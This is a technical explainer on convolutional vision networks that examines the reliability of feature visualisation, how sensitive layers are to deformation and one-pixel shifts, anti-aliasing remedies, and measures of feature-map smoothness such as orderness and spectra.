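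Suppose three neighbouring cells have values 0, 1 and 0. In a conv1_1 map, which needs no enlargement, the brightness jumps from 0 to 1 between one pixel and the next. In an enlarged conv5_3 map, the brightness takes 16 pixels to rise to 1 and another 16 to fall back. The two maps are equally rough from cell to cell, but the deeper one looks 16 times as smooth. Enlarging a 14-by-14 grid of random numbers in the same way also produces soft blobs.

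Network Dissection reasonably uses bilinear interpolation to align feature maps with its human labels. But to judge how smooth a map is, a researcher has to compare neighbouring cells before enlargement, or at least display each cell as a flat square.

### One picture for each unit

A single optimised picture can also suggest the wrong detector, as with unit 143 of mixed4a, which seemed to detect dogs' heads but mostly follows fur. Google Research exposed the mistake with a reward for differences between images. The reward is based on the Gram matrices that Gatys and colleagues used to describe textures. For images a and b with Gram matrices G_a and G_b, it is

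diversity = −Σ_(a≠b) cos(G_a, G_b)

where cos is the cosine similarity of two matrices written out as lists of numbers. It is 1 when the lists are proportional to each other, so images with the same mixture of features receive the lowest reward.

Google Research warns that this pressure can introduce unrelated features, such as eyes. An eye in one of the diverse images is therefore weak evidence that the unit detects eyes, but an image that excites the unit without containing eyes is much stronger evidence that eyes aren't necessary to excite it.

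Gram matrices discard position, so the reward encourages the images to differ in texture more than in layout. The method is therefore good at showing that a unit responds to different textures, but less likely to show that it responds to the same features in a different arrangement. Responding to rearranged features is what distinguishes a texture detector from many part detectors.

### Does the network process the pictures like photographs?

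An optimised image is a useful guide to a unit's ordinary behaviour only if it excites the unit for the same reasons a photograph does. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested this in InceptionV1 in *Don't trust your eyes*. They randomly chose ten classes and generated ten images for the last-layer unit corresponding to each class. They then compared the activity that these images and correctly classified photographs produced in every earlier layer.

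They measured similarity with Spearman correlation, which is high when two images produce responses in a layer that follow a similar order from weakest to strongest. They rescaled it so that 1 was the typical similarity of two photographs from the same class and 0 was that of two photographs from different classes. The optimised images scored about 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, which means that the activity from an optimised cat was no more like that from cat photographs than like that from photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

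Unfamiliar subject matter is not enough to explain the low scores of optimised images. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation with NINCO, a collection of photographs of things outside the ImageNet classes. Pairs of NINCO photographs from the same class still produced much more similar activity than optimised images and ordinary photographs did, except in the last few layers.

The comparison includes position as well as content. Activity in the first convolutional layer, for example, has 802,816 values, one for each channel at each position. An optimised image that repeats a cat's ear across the frame will therefore score badly, even if the same units detect the ear in a photograph. The experiment covered class units in one network, not the hidden units used to describe the progression from textures to parts. It is good evidence that optimised images don't reproduce normal processing,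 but it doesn't show that any particular texture or part label is wrong.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that visualisations can be completely wrong. They modified one layer of a ResNet-50 so that all 512 units produced nearly identical visualisations, without changing the network's accuracy. They added filters that are inactive on photographs and respond only at the extreme activation levels that optimisation reaches.

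The underlying problem is that an optimised image approximates the input at which a function is largest, but gives little information about the function's other values. For example, suppose two functions are both 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. The first stays at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rises, while the second rises to 1 by x = 0.5 and then stays there. They have the same minimum and maximum, but at x = 0.5 they differ by 1, the most that their range allows.

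Geirhos and colleagues proved that the same difficulty affects several broad classes of function, including neural networks in general. Their proof covers only the worst case, and they do not establish how often ordinary training produces such misleading units.

### Can people predict responses from the pictures?

Even an unusual picture may help people understand a unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* by asking people to predict how InceptionV1's channels would respond to images. In each trial, participants saw nine images that strongly excited a channel and nine that had the opposite effect, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The explanatory images were either optimised with the channel objective or taken from ImageNet.

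Participants chose correctly 82% of the time with optimised images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Experts did no better than other participants. Units the researchers had selected as easy to interpret gave slightly better results than randomly chosen units, but the difference was not statistically significant. Photographs were more helpful in most layers, so the result doesn't depend on the low-level or high-level units alone.

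Optimised pictures therefore contain useful information, but less than a set of photographs. Photographs had an advantage in this task, however, which is one reason for caution. If a channel detects dog snouts and most dogs stand on grass, a participant who thinks it detects grass will still often choose the right photograph.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues reduced this advantage by using two copies of the same photograph (*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, 2021). A square 90 pixels wide covered a different region in each copy, and participants chose the copy they thought would excite the unit more. Someone who knows the unit detects snouts should choose the copy with the snout visible, even if both copies contain grass.

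Accuracy was 60% without explanatory images, 67% with optimised images and 66% to 67% with alternatives including ordinary photographs, partly blurred photographs and a mixture of photographs and optimised images. Always choosing the copy in which more of the main object was visible gave 63%. The square covers about a sixth of a 224-pixel image, so the test cannot assess fine distinctions such as eye against surrounding fur. Still, Zimmermann and colleagues found that optimised images were no better than photographs in this test at separating causes from things that merely occur together, which supporters consider the main advantage of optimised images.

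Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine networks for *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023). No newer network was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. With photographs as explanations, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network, and optimised pictures were less helpful for every network. Training a ResNet-50 to resist adversarial examples made its optimised pictures more useful, which fits the idea that adversarial patterns are part of the reason such pictures help less than photographs.

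Performance also fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues made the task slightly harder. They replaced the photographs that activated a unit most and least with ones closer to the middle of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. With optimised pictures, accuracy for a ResNet-50 dropped almost to chance. People who can recognise the image that most activates a unit may therefore know little about its ordinary responses.

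For most of the nine networks, a layer's depth did not predict how well people understood its units. This is not evidence for or against the progression from textures to parts, since people can match patches of fur as easily as wheels.

The absolute scores in these choice tasks are probably too high. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the task but replaced the strongly exciting photographs with ones from the middle of the range, which contain almost no information about the unit. Participants should have scored 50%, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could apparently eliminate one photograph because it resembled the images the unit did not respond to. However, elimination cannot explain why photographs helped participants more than optimised pictures, because Borowski and colleagues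 found the same result when they showed only strongly exciting images.

### Better pictures and causal tests

Recent methods are designed to make pictures more natural without losing the connection to the unit. One of them, MACO, fixes the strength of each frequency at that of a typical photograph and adjusts only the alignment of the waves. This removes much of the noise, but the distribution of coarse and fine detail then comes from the photographs and not from the unit. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) compared MACO with the older method in an experiment based on covered image regions. People found a vision transformer significantly harder to interpret than ResNet-50 or VGG-16. All the units came from the output layer, so the result is not evidence about differences with depth.

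Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) found in *VITAL* that older methods still produce repetitive patterns for current networks. Their method collects image patches that strongly excite a unit, then adjusts a new image until each channel in selected earlier layers has the same distribution of responses as it does for those patches. This discourages repetition, because the image has to match the patches rather than maximise a response. If a channel's responses to a patch are 0, 0, 0 and 9 at four positions, an image that gives 9 at all four is a poor match.

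However, because the method compares sorted values, an image that gives 9, 0, 0 and 0 is a perfect match. The method can control how many eyes appear but not directly where. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that complex spatial arrangements remain difficult. Their pictures are therefore better suited to showing which features matter than how they must be arranged for a unit to respond.

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat the choice of picture as a problem of probability. If p(x) is the probability of an image x among natural images and s(x) is the response of the feature under study, they draw pictures from the distribution

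q(x) = p(x) · exp(β · s(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β at 0, the result is an ordinary natural image. Increasing β favours images that excite the feature more strongly. For a given average response, this distribution stays as close as possible to that of natural images, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Zhou and colleagues also criticise collecting every photograph that produces a response above some threshold. When strong responses are rare, most of these photographs lie just above the threshold, so a small change in it can change much of the collection. Their own method uses a diffusion model to supply p(x). As with other learned constraints, a convincing snout may therefore come partly from the diffusion model's training on images of dogs.

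Other work looks for the part of a photograph that causes a response. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) estimated how much each image patch contributed to the response of features that sparse autoencoders had recovered from a vision transformer. They then added patches to a blank image, starting with those that contributed most. This restored the response more quickly than starting with the patches where the feature was most active. A feature's response is therefore not always caused by the patches where it is strongest.

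Han and colleagues inspected 100 features in each layer of a transformer by hand and found that the area where a feature was most active didn't always show what had activated it. One feature was most active on the background of a photograph, but the patches responsible showed spilled pills. Another appeared to detect an open mouth but also needed eyes and a nose. They found few such mismatches before layer 9, but about 14% at layer 22. This figure doesn't apply to convolutional networks, because transformers combine distant patches so easily, but it is a reason not to identify a part from the brightest area of a map alone.

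Colin and colleagues also replaced the choice task in a study of six vision transformers. After seeing an optimised picture, nine photographs and heat maps for a feature, participants either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or described it in words. Networks whose features were, on average, concentrated in smaller regions had features that were easier to locate (correlation 0.91). This is compatible with Zimmermann and colleagues' earlier finding of no reliable relation of this kind among individual units, because the correlation is between averages for whole networks.

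People's confidence was a poor guide to their understanding. Participants were more confident describing the features of DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels, than those of any other model tested, but they scored lowest when they tried to locate those features. A picture that seems easy to name therefore does not by itself establish what a feature detects.

### What photographs and weights confirm

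Defenders of feature visualisation accept many of these limits. Google Research wrote that the method would never give a satisfactory understanding alone, and used photographs to check its interpretation of unit 143. Geirhos and colleagues also recommend using optimised pictures alongside other evidence to explore, but not to confirm a hypothesis.

Zeiler and Fergus found the same broad order, with textures in earlier layers than animal parts, using only photographs and projections from them, without optimisation or smoothness constraints. The order therefore cannot come entirely from jitter, total variation or the channel objective. Photographs have a similar problem with receptive fields, though. A patch 14 pixels wide cannot show a whole dog's head, while one 196 pixels wide will often contain a recognisable object or part, even if the unit responds only to its surface.

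Circuit weights depend less on the visualisations. No visualisation regulariser could have put windows above wheels in the car detector's weights, or separated left from right in the dog-head circuits. The weights can also show parts that tiling hides in the visualisations, as in mixed3a.

Yet the weights only connect one unit to another. To interpret the car circuit, Olah and colleagues first had to identify the earlier units as window and wheel detectors, partly by using optimised pictures. Someone could accept the arrangement of the weights and still doubt whether the "wheel" unit detects wheels or a texture of dark rings. The evidence for the curve detectors in mixed3b is stronger, because the tests with artificial curves and hand-set weights didn't depend on an optimised picture. But those tests concern a simple shape, not a texture or a part of an object.

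## Whether deeper layers are less sensitive to small spatial changes

Researchers can measure deformation sensitivity without visualising any unit. They warp a photograph slightly, run both versions through the network and compare each layer's responses. These measurements avoid the objections to feature visualisation, but they do not show whether a layer detects textures or parts. Here, a "smoother" layer is one that is less sensitive to deformation, and smooth filters are one possible cause.

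In trained convolutional networks, deeper layers are usually less sensitive to small smooth warps than earlier layers, at least relative to random noise. Shifting a photograph by one pixel can still change the label the network gives it.

### Formulas for sensitivity and filter smoothness

Let f(x) be a layer's responses to an image x, written as one long list, and let τ(x) be the same image after a random smooth warp. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, compare the effect of the warp with the difference between two unrelated images, x₁ and x₂:

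D = average of ‖f(τ(x)) − f(x)‖² / average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences between two lists. D is 0 if the warp doesn't change the layer's responses, and close to 1 if it changes them about as much as switching to a different photograph would. The denominator makes layers comparable even though they differ in the number and typical size of their responses.

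Noise sensitivity, G, has the same denominator as D, but its numerator is the average of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖², where η is random noise that changes the pixels by the same total amount as the warp. The ratio R = D/G is the relative sensitivity. A layer with D = 0.02 and G = 0.2 has R = 0.1, so a warp changes its responses a tenth as much, in squared distance, as noise of equal size.

The ratio R distinguishes tolerance of warps from insensitivity to all small changes. But R can also fall because G rises, even if D stays the same.

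Petrini and colleagues warp an image by displacing its pixels by a sum of sine waves of random strength. They leave out the finest waves and keep the image's border fixed. Most of their results use a typical displacement of one pixel at the centre, because the effect of smaller warps depends heavily on how the software interpolates between pixels.

For filter smoothness, Ruderman and colleagues use the normalised total variation of the weights W:

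TV(W) / ‖W‖₁ = (sum of absolute differences between neighbouring weights) / (sum of absolute weights)

Lower values mean smoother filters. A filter with equal weights scores 0. The vertical-edge filter with rows 1, 0, −1; 2, 0, −2; and 1, 0, −1 scores 1.5, because the absolute differences between neighbours add up to 12 and the absolute weights add up to 8. Random weights score higher, at about 12√2/9, or 1.89. A 3-by-3 filter has 12 pairs of neighbours and 9 weights, and two independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero differ on average by √2 times the average size of one draw. Ruderman and colleagues measured about 1.87 in their untrained networks, whose initial weights came from a bell curve with its extremes cut off.

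### Networks with and without pooling

Ruderman and colleagues measured distance by the angle between two lists of responses instead of the squared difference. They then divided it by the median distance between pairs of images. They report similar results with Euclidean distance. For ImageNet photographs, they placed a 5-by-5 grid of control points on the image, moved each point at random by up to 10 pixels in each direction, and fitted a smooth warp to the new positions. For CIFAR-10, they used a 3-by-3 grid and a limit of 2 pixels.

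The networks were variants of VGG that differed only in how they halved the size of their maps. On ImageNet, one variant used max-pooling and the other used a learned 2-by-2 convolution that moved two cells at a time, followed by a ReLU. On CIFAR-10, the researchers also tried average pooling, the learned convolution without a ReLU, and plain subsampling, which keeps only the top left cell of each 2-by-2 block. They trained each variant five times from different random weights.

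Before training, the networks with max-pooling were less sensitive to warps than those without it, as people commonly expect. During training, the networks without pooling became more stable, while those with max-pooling became significantly more sensitive. All the variants ended up with a similar pattern of sensitivity across their layers. Ruderman and colleagues conclude that pooling makes a network too stable at the start, so training has to undo some of the effect.

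Filter smoothness helps to explain how networks without pooling become stable. The more Ruderman and colleagues blurred the random initial filters, the less sensitive the networks were. In tasks where each class consisted of warped copies of one handwritten digit, networks learned smoother filters when the warps were stronger. Training on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet also made the filters in every variant smoother than their starting value of 1.87.

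Smoother filters cannot be the whole explanation, however, because in the networks with max-pooling, sensitivity increased even though the filters became smoother. Some other effect of training, perhaps a change in how the layers combine their channels, must have outweighed the effect of the smoother filters.

Filters do not always become smoother with depth either. Their smoothness rose from layer to layer in the networks trained on ImageNet but fell in those trained on CIFAR-10.

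The agreement between variants also depended on training with meaningful labels. When Ruderman and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels, different ways of shrinking the maps led to very different patterns of sensitivity. All these results are averages over one family of random warps, so they don't rule out large changes under a few particular warps.

### Relative sensitivity falls with depth after training

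Petrini and colleagues found that R was about 1 at every depth before training, meaning warps and noise of equal size had about the same effect. After training, R fell steadily from layer to layer. At the output of a ResNet or an EfficientNet, it was generally between 0.01 and 0.1.

Convolution and pooling don't guarantee this fall. For LeNet, an early network with two convolutional layers and max-pooling, the value fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets.

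Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, a network's error rate on test images was roughly 0.2 × √R. By this formula, a network with an R of 0.04 would misclassify 4% of images, and one with an R of 0.01 would misclassify 2%. The correlation between R and the error rate was 0.97 on logarithmic scales, and Tomasini and Wyart found a similar relation in their artificial data. This relation doesn't establish that a low R causes good classification, since learning better features could produce both.

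The result is weaker for D alone. As Petrini and colleagues enlarged the training set, G always rose, but D rose for some combinations of network and dataset and fell for others. More accurate networks therefore react more strongly to noise, and they differ from less accurate ones in how weakly they react to warps compared with noise.

Tomasini and colleagues then asked how much of the fall in R comes from pooling over neighbouring positions (spatial pooling) and how much from pooling over related channels (channel pooling). To separate the two, they randomly rewired the connections between the channels of successive layers in trained VGG networks, without changing the weights inside any filter. Rewiring destroys channel pooling, because a filter no longer receives the channels it learned to combine, but each filter still averages over positions.

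The networks must use both spatial and channel pooling, because the effect of rewiring lay between what either alone would produce. Rewiring would have left the curve of R against depth unchanged if the networks had used only spatial pooling, and would have stopped R from falling with depth if they had used only channel pooling.

On CIFAR-10, rewiring made the most difference at layers 1, 7 and 8 of VGG11, the layers whose filters did not become smoother with training. On ImageNet, only the first layer's filters did not become smoother. Tomasini and colleagues judged smoothness by comparing each 3-by-3 filter with nine wave patterns, from completely even to rapidly alternating. In the layers that became smoother, training shifted the filters towards the low-frequency patterns.

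Image size may explain the difference between the datasets. By layers 7 and 8 of VGG11, four pooling steps have reduced a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image to a map of 2 by 2 cells, which leaves little to average over. A 224-pixel ImageNet photograph still has 14 by 14 cells at that depth. This explanation would also fit Ruderman and colleagues' finding that filters become less smooth with depth only on CIFAR-10.

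### Why repeated averaging lowers sensitivity

Tomasini and colleagues analysed the effect of spatial pooling on a simple task. Each image contains two bright pixels on an empty background, and the label depends on whether they are closer together than a set distance. No image has its bright pixels separated by close to this distance, so moving one of them by one step doesn't change the label. The network can therefore discard exact positions, and averaging is an easy way to do so.

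Small networks trained on a one-dimensional version of the task learned nearly uniform filters. Training changed the average first-layer filter from (0.013, 0.002, −0.007) to (0.29, 0.26, 0.29). The derivation assumes perfectly uniform filters and treats all channels as identical.

Consider first a stack without stride. Repeated averaging turns a bright pixel into the bell curve of the effective receptive field, whose standard deviation, A, grows with the square root of the number of layers. If the bright pixel moves by one position, so does the curve. The change at each position is then approximately the slope of the curve, which is proportional to its height divided by A. Squaring gives a relative change proportional to 1/A², or more exactly

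‖change‖² / ‖curve‖² ≈ 1 / (2A²)

With filters 3 pixels wide, A is 2 after 6 layers and 4 after 24 layers. The relative change falls from 1/8 to 1/32.

In the second case, the stride equals the filter width F. After k layers, each cell covers a separate block of A = F^k pixels, and a one-pixel move matters only if it crosses a block's border. Sensitivity is therefore proportional to 1/A, as with the pooling windows described earlier. The effective field grows much faster with depth than it does without stride, so sensitivity still falls faster from one layer to the next.

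Noise sensitivity rises because the ReLU stops random noise from cancelling when it is averaged. Suppose a block of 16 pixels contains noise values of +1 and −1 in random order. Their sum is 0 on average and typically about 4 in size. A ReLU in the first layer turns the negative values into zeros, so the sum is now about 8 and grows in proportion to A, the number of pixels in the block. The squared sum grows in proportion to A², but the number of blocks falls in proportion to 1/A, so the total squared effect of the noise grows in proportion to A, while the response to a bright pixel does not grow with A.

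Without stride, the rectified noise spreads into a nearly even background. The bell curve gets lower, and its total squared value shrinks in proportion to 1/A. The ratio again grows in proportion to A.

| | No stride | Stride equal to filter width |
|---|---|---|
| Effective receptive field A after k layers | proportional to √k | F^k |
| Deformation sensitivity D | proportional to 1/A² | proportional to 1/A |
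| Noise sensitivity G | proportional to A | proportional to A |
| Relative sensitivity R | proportional to 1/A³ | proportional to 1/A² |

The measurements matched these predictions in most layers of the small networks. Before training, neither D nor G changed with depth. The theory explains why averaging can lower D and raise G at the same time, as happens in networks trained on photographs. It doesn't predict the exact curve for a network such as VGG-16, which mixes stride-1 convolutions with stride-2 pooling layers and also pools across channels.

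Without stride, every one-pixel shift changes the responses a little, whereas with stride, most shifts change nothing but a few move the entire response into another cell. An average such as D does not show these rare large jumps.

### One-pixel shifts and aliasing

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often shifting an image by one pixel changes a network's top label. They tested two versions each of VGG-16 and ResNet-50, among other networks, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they shifted a crop of the kind used in training, the label changed for 5–6% of images with VGG-16 and 6–14% with ResNet-50. When they instead shrank the photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the label changed for 11–18% of images with VGG-16 and 20–29% with ResNet-50. People could not see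 the difference between the two images in a pair.

Subsampling is the main cause of sensitivity to small shifts. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of a row of responses 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Max-pooling with a window of two cells and a stride of two gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one cell, each window contains a 0 and a 1, so the result is 1, 1, 1, 1 and the stripes are lost.

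This is aliasing, the distortion that occurs when samples are too far apart to record a pattern. By the sampling theorem, samples can represent a wave faithfully only if there are more than two per cycle. Finer waves appear as coarser ones, whose form depends on where the samples fall.

A detector that responds only when a part lies exactly at the centre of its receptive field is especially vulnerable to small shifts. Azulay and Weiss point out that with a stride of two, it might respond when the part is centred on an even-numbered pixel and miss it on an odd-numbered one. A more broadly tuned detector would still respond somewhat in the neighbouring cells.

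These problems accumulate with depth. Azulay and Weiss trained new classifiers on the responses of intermediate layers and shifted the images by one pixel. The predicted label changed less than 5% of the time for classifiers trained on early layers, and more often towards the end of the network. Zhang found a similar trend in a VGG network with 13 weighted layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Up to the first subsampling step, shifting the image shifted the feature maps by exactly the same amount. Each subsampling step after that made the match worse, except for shifts that were a multiple of the accumulated stride.

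D and R measure different properties, so this is consistent with the fall in R with depth. A feature map is shift-equivariant if it moves along with the image, and shift-invariant if it stays the same when the image moves. D compares the responses at each fixed position, so it measures a lack of invariance. Suppose an early map contains a line one cell wide. When the image moves by one pixel, the line moves into cells that were empty, so D is large even though the map is perfectly equivariant and the sum of its responses is unchanged. In a deep map, most cells may change only slightly while the sum rises or falls.

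The tests also use different images. A warp with fixed borders keeps the whole scene in view, whereas moving a crop removes a strip of pixels on one side and adds one on the other. Petrini and colleagues cite this difference and the unusual appearance of some test images as reasons why the earlier shift experiments don't settle the question about smooth warps. They also suggest that the outputs of accurate networks change steeply near the boundary between two classes. A network can change its label for a photograph close to such a boundary even if it is stable for most photographs.

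Sensitivity to small shifts also depends on the training images. Azulay and Weiss scored each photograph by its similarity to the ten most similar images in the training set. One-pixel shifts almost never changed the network's label for photographs with close matches, but changed it nearly 30% of the time for photographs without them. They found that photographers tend to centre objects and show them at similar sizes, so a network can do well in training without learning to tolerate shifts in other kinds of image.

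### What blurring before subsampling achieves

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before discarding samples. Zhang applied this to max-pooling by splitting it into two steps. The network first takes the maximum at every position, which is harmless, and then blurs the result before keeping every second cell. In the striped example, blurring with weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 changes the two outputs to (0.5, 1, 0.5, 1) and (0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75). Their squared difference falls from 2 to 0.25.

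Zhang retrained several networks with this change and measured how often they gave the same label to two randomly shifted versions of a photograph. The table gives results for a blur 5 cells wide on ImageNet and 7 cells wide on CIFAR-10.

| Network and training images | Same label, without blur | Same label, with blur | Accuracy, without blur | Accuracy, with blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 78.2% | 82.5% | 56.6% | 56.6% |
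| VGG-16, ImageNet | 88.5% | 90.2% | 71.6% | 72.3% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 89.2% | 91.3% | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 without random shifts | 88.1% | 98.1% | 91.6% | 93.0% |
| VGG-13, CIFAR-10 with random shifts | 96.6% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 93.2% |

Blurring almost solved the problem on CIFAR-10 but removed only about a fifth of the disagreements for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network also learned smoother filters with blurring, as measured by normalised total variation. When Zhang let training adjust the weights of a 5-cell blur, agreement on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3% with no loss of accuracy. Ordinary training evidently does little to make networks stable under every shift, which fits the earlier result that training makes networks with max-pooling less stable.

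Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's ImageNet networks on shrunken photographs and found that a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. They attribute this to the ReLUs. For example, blurring and subsampling might turn a single spike into 0, 4, 4, 0, and the same spike moved by one cell into 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows sum to 8, but if the next layer subtracts 5 and applies a ReLU, the first row becomes all zeros while the second keeps a positive value. An earlier blur cannot prevent this, because the ReLU creates sharp new detail.

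*The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) supports this explanation with a layer-by-layer analysis. It measured how far each layer departs from perfect equivariance under an extremely small shift, and how much later layers amplify or reduce that error. In convolutional networks, much of the final error came from subsampling and from ReLUs or similar functions. Tests that shift images only by whole pixels miss the ReLUs' contribution.

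Gruver and colleagues also compared hundreds of trained networks and found that larger and more accurate ones tended to be more equivariant. Some vision transformers, whose design doesn't require equivariance, were more equivariant than convolutional networks, so training can make up for much of the equivariance an architecture lacks.

Removing subsampling altogether solves the problem for shifts. Azulay and Weiss trained such a network on CIFAR-10. It was about as accurate as a version with subsampling, and its output did not change when they moved an image across a black background. This approach is impractical for large photographs because full-size maps in every layer require too much computation.

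Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, still subsample the map, but they use its content to decide which cells to keep. In Zhang's example, a rule that always kept the set of cells with the larger total would choose 1, 1, 1, 1 both before and after the shift. Their networks gave the same label under every shift they tested, even before training.

### Newer networks and realistic shifts

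Perfect results of this kind usually depend on cyclic shifts, in which pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. When a camera turns slightly, new content enters the picture instead. Shifman and Weiss (*Lost in Translation*, 2024) imitated this by moving a 224-pixel crop within a 256-pixel photograph. They checked whether any one-pixel shift changed the predicted label, and whether any such shift changed which of 1,300 other photographs of the same class had the most similar representation. Their tests included the transformer DINOv2 and an alias-free convolutional network designed to be unaffected by cyclic shifts.

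| Network | Label changed | Most similar photograph changed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 14% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network | 6% | 34% |
| DINOv2 | 7% | 38% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 3% | 10% |

The right-hand column probably exaggerates the instability. Among 1,300 photographs of one class, several may be almost equally similar to the original, so a tiny change in the representation can alter which one ranks first. The left-hand column is easier to interpret and shows that newer networks are more stable than ResNet-50, but not fully stable.

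Avoiding aliasing throughout a network also makes training much slower. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) redesigned a transformer that contains some convolutional layers. The new model's predicted label stayed the same under 99.5% of random cyclic shifts by whole pixels, compared with 91.4% for the original. Its accuracy was almost unchanged at 81.8%, but training took 487 hours instead of 69. A version with the content-dependent subsampling of Chaman and Dokmanić reached 100% for whole-pixel shifts but only 94.0% for half-pixel shifts.

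*Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports that averaging each final feature map over all positions makes VGG-based networks much more tolerant of shifts. The networks' accuracy still rises and falls as the image moves, with peaks where the shift matches the pooling stride.

Shifman and Weiss removed most of the sensitivity to small shifts without changing the network. Their method scores every slightly smaller crop of a photograph with a fixed formula and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. After a one-pixel shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives the same pixels. With DINOv2, this reduced the share of photographs whose label could change from 7% to about 1%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%.

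## Whether the feature maps themselves become smoother

Low deformation sensitivity doesn't guarantee smooth feature maps. Read most literally, the claim that representations become spatially smoother with depth means that neighboring cells within a single map differ less in later layers. Measurements mostly contradict this, since the maps of trained convolutional networks tend to become rougher from cell to cell. But pooling also makes the maps coarser relative to the photograph, so the answer depends on whether distance is measured in map cells or in pixels of the photograph.

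### Orderness and spectra

Spatial orderness, the measure that Ghosh and colleagues introduced, compares cells two steps apart with cells one step apart. If q is a neighbour of cell p, and r is one step further away, the orderness of a map f is

orderness = average of (f(p) − f(r))² / average of (f(p) − f(q))² − 1

In the row 0, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, which drifts upwards, neighbours always differ by 1, so their average squared difference is 1. For cells two apart, the squared differences are 4, 0, 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. The orderness is therefore 2/1 − 1 = 1. Shuffling the same numbers into 0, 3, 3, 1, 4, 2, 1, 2 makes both averages 4, so neighbours are no more alike than cells two apart and the orderness drops to 0.

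A random walk, in which each step is independent of the one before, typically has a value of 1. A steady ramp has a value of 3, because doubling the distance quadruples the squared difference. A row that alternates between 0 and 1 has a value of −1, because cells two apart are identical.

Neighbouring pixels can be correlated across a set of images even when the orderness is 0. Ghosh and colleagues give the example of images that each have their own uniform brightness plus some random noise. Neighbouring pixels are correlated in this set because a bright image is bright everywhere.

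The other common measure is the Fourier spectrum, which describes a map as a sum of waves. The lowest frequency, 0, represents the map's average level, and the highest, π, represents a wave that repeats every two cells. In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) subtract the logarithm of the amplitude at 0 from the logarithm of the amplitude at π, so a higher result means a rougher map. In a single row, the amplitude at 0 is the sum of the values, and the amplitude at π is the absolute value of their sum with alternating signs. These are 8 and 4 for the row 3, 1, 3, 1, which gives ln(4/8) = −0.69, while both are 8 for 4, 0, 4, 0, which gives 0. A map with a single non-zero cell also gives 0, because an isolated spike contains all frequencies equally.

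### Distance in cells and distance in pixels

Both measures use distance in cells, but neighbouring cells in deeper layers are further apart in the image. The finest pattern a map can represent is one cycle per 2 image pixels at a stride of 1, and one cycle per 32 pixels at a stride of 16, as at conv5_3 of VGG-16. A deep map may therefore change sharply between neighbouring cells and still vary only at a coarse scale across the image.

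Suppose a channel's response rises and falls across a photograph in a wave that repeats every 64 pixels. A wave that repeats every N cells has an orderness of 1 + 2cos(2π/N), so the same wave gets a different score at each of VGG-16's strides:

| Stride (pixels) | Finest wave the map can hold (pixels per cycle) | Cells per cycle of the 64-pixel wave | Orderness of the 64-pixel wave |
|---|---|---|---|
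| 1 | 2 | 64 | 2.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 32 | 2.96 |
| 4 | 8 | 16 | 2.85 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 2.41 |
| 16 | 32 | 4 | 1.00 |

The pattern in the photograph is unchanged, but its orderness falls by two thirds. Subsampling alone can make a map rougher when distance is measured in cells. When distance is measured in pixels, subsampling makes the map smoother, because it removes the finest spatial variation regardless of what the network has learned.

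Roughness can be measured in feature-map cells or image pixels, depending on the purpose. The next layer's filters combine neighbouring cells, so roughness measured in cells describes the input they receive. Measuring how finely a layer can represent a photograph requires distances in pixels. Enlarging a deep map for display obscures the difference between the two units.

### Spectra in ResNet

Park and Kim computed the spectra of feature maps in a trained ResNet and a trained vision transformer, averaging over channels and all the test images. The ResNet tended to amplify high frequencies, while the transformer tended to reduce them. They conclude that convolutions act as high-pass filters, which favour fine variation, and that self-attention, which a transformer uses to combine patches, acts as a low-pass filter.

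This is direct evidence against the simple claim, but it measures frequency relative to each map's own cells. The highest frequency is always one cycle per two cells, whatever the map's resolution, so the ResNet's subsampling may account for some of the increase. Park and Kim also measured the variance of the responses within a map. In the ResNet, it grew within each stage (a run of layers with the same stride) and peaked at the stage's end. Subsampling cannot explain growth within a stage, but higher variance does not necessarily mean a rougher map, since doubling every response quadruples the variance without changing the shape of the spectrum.

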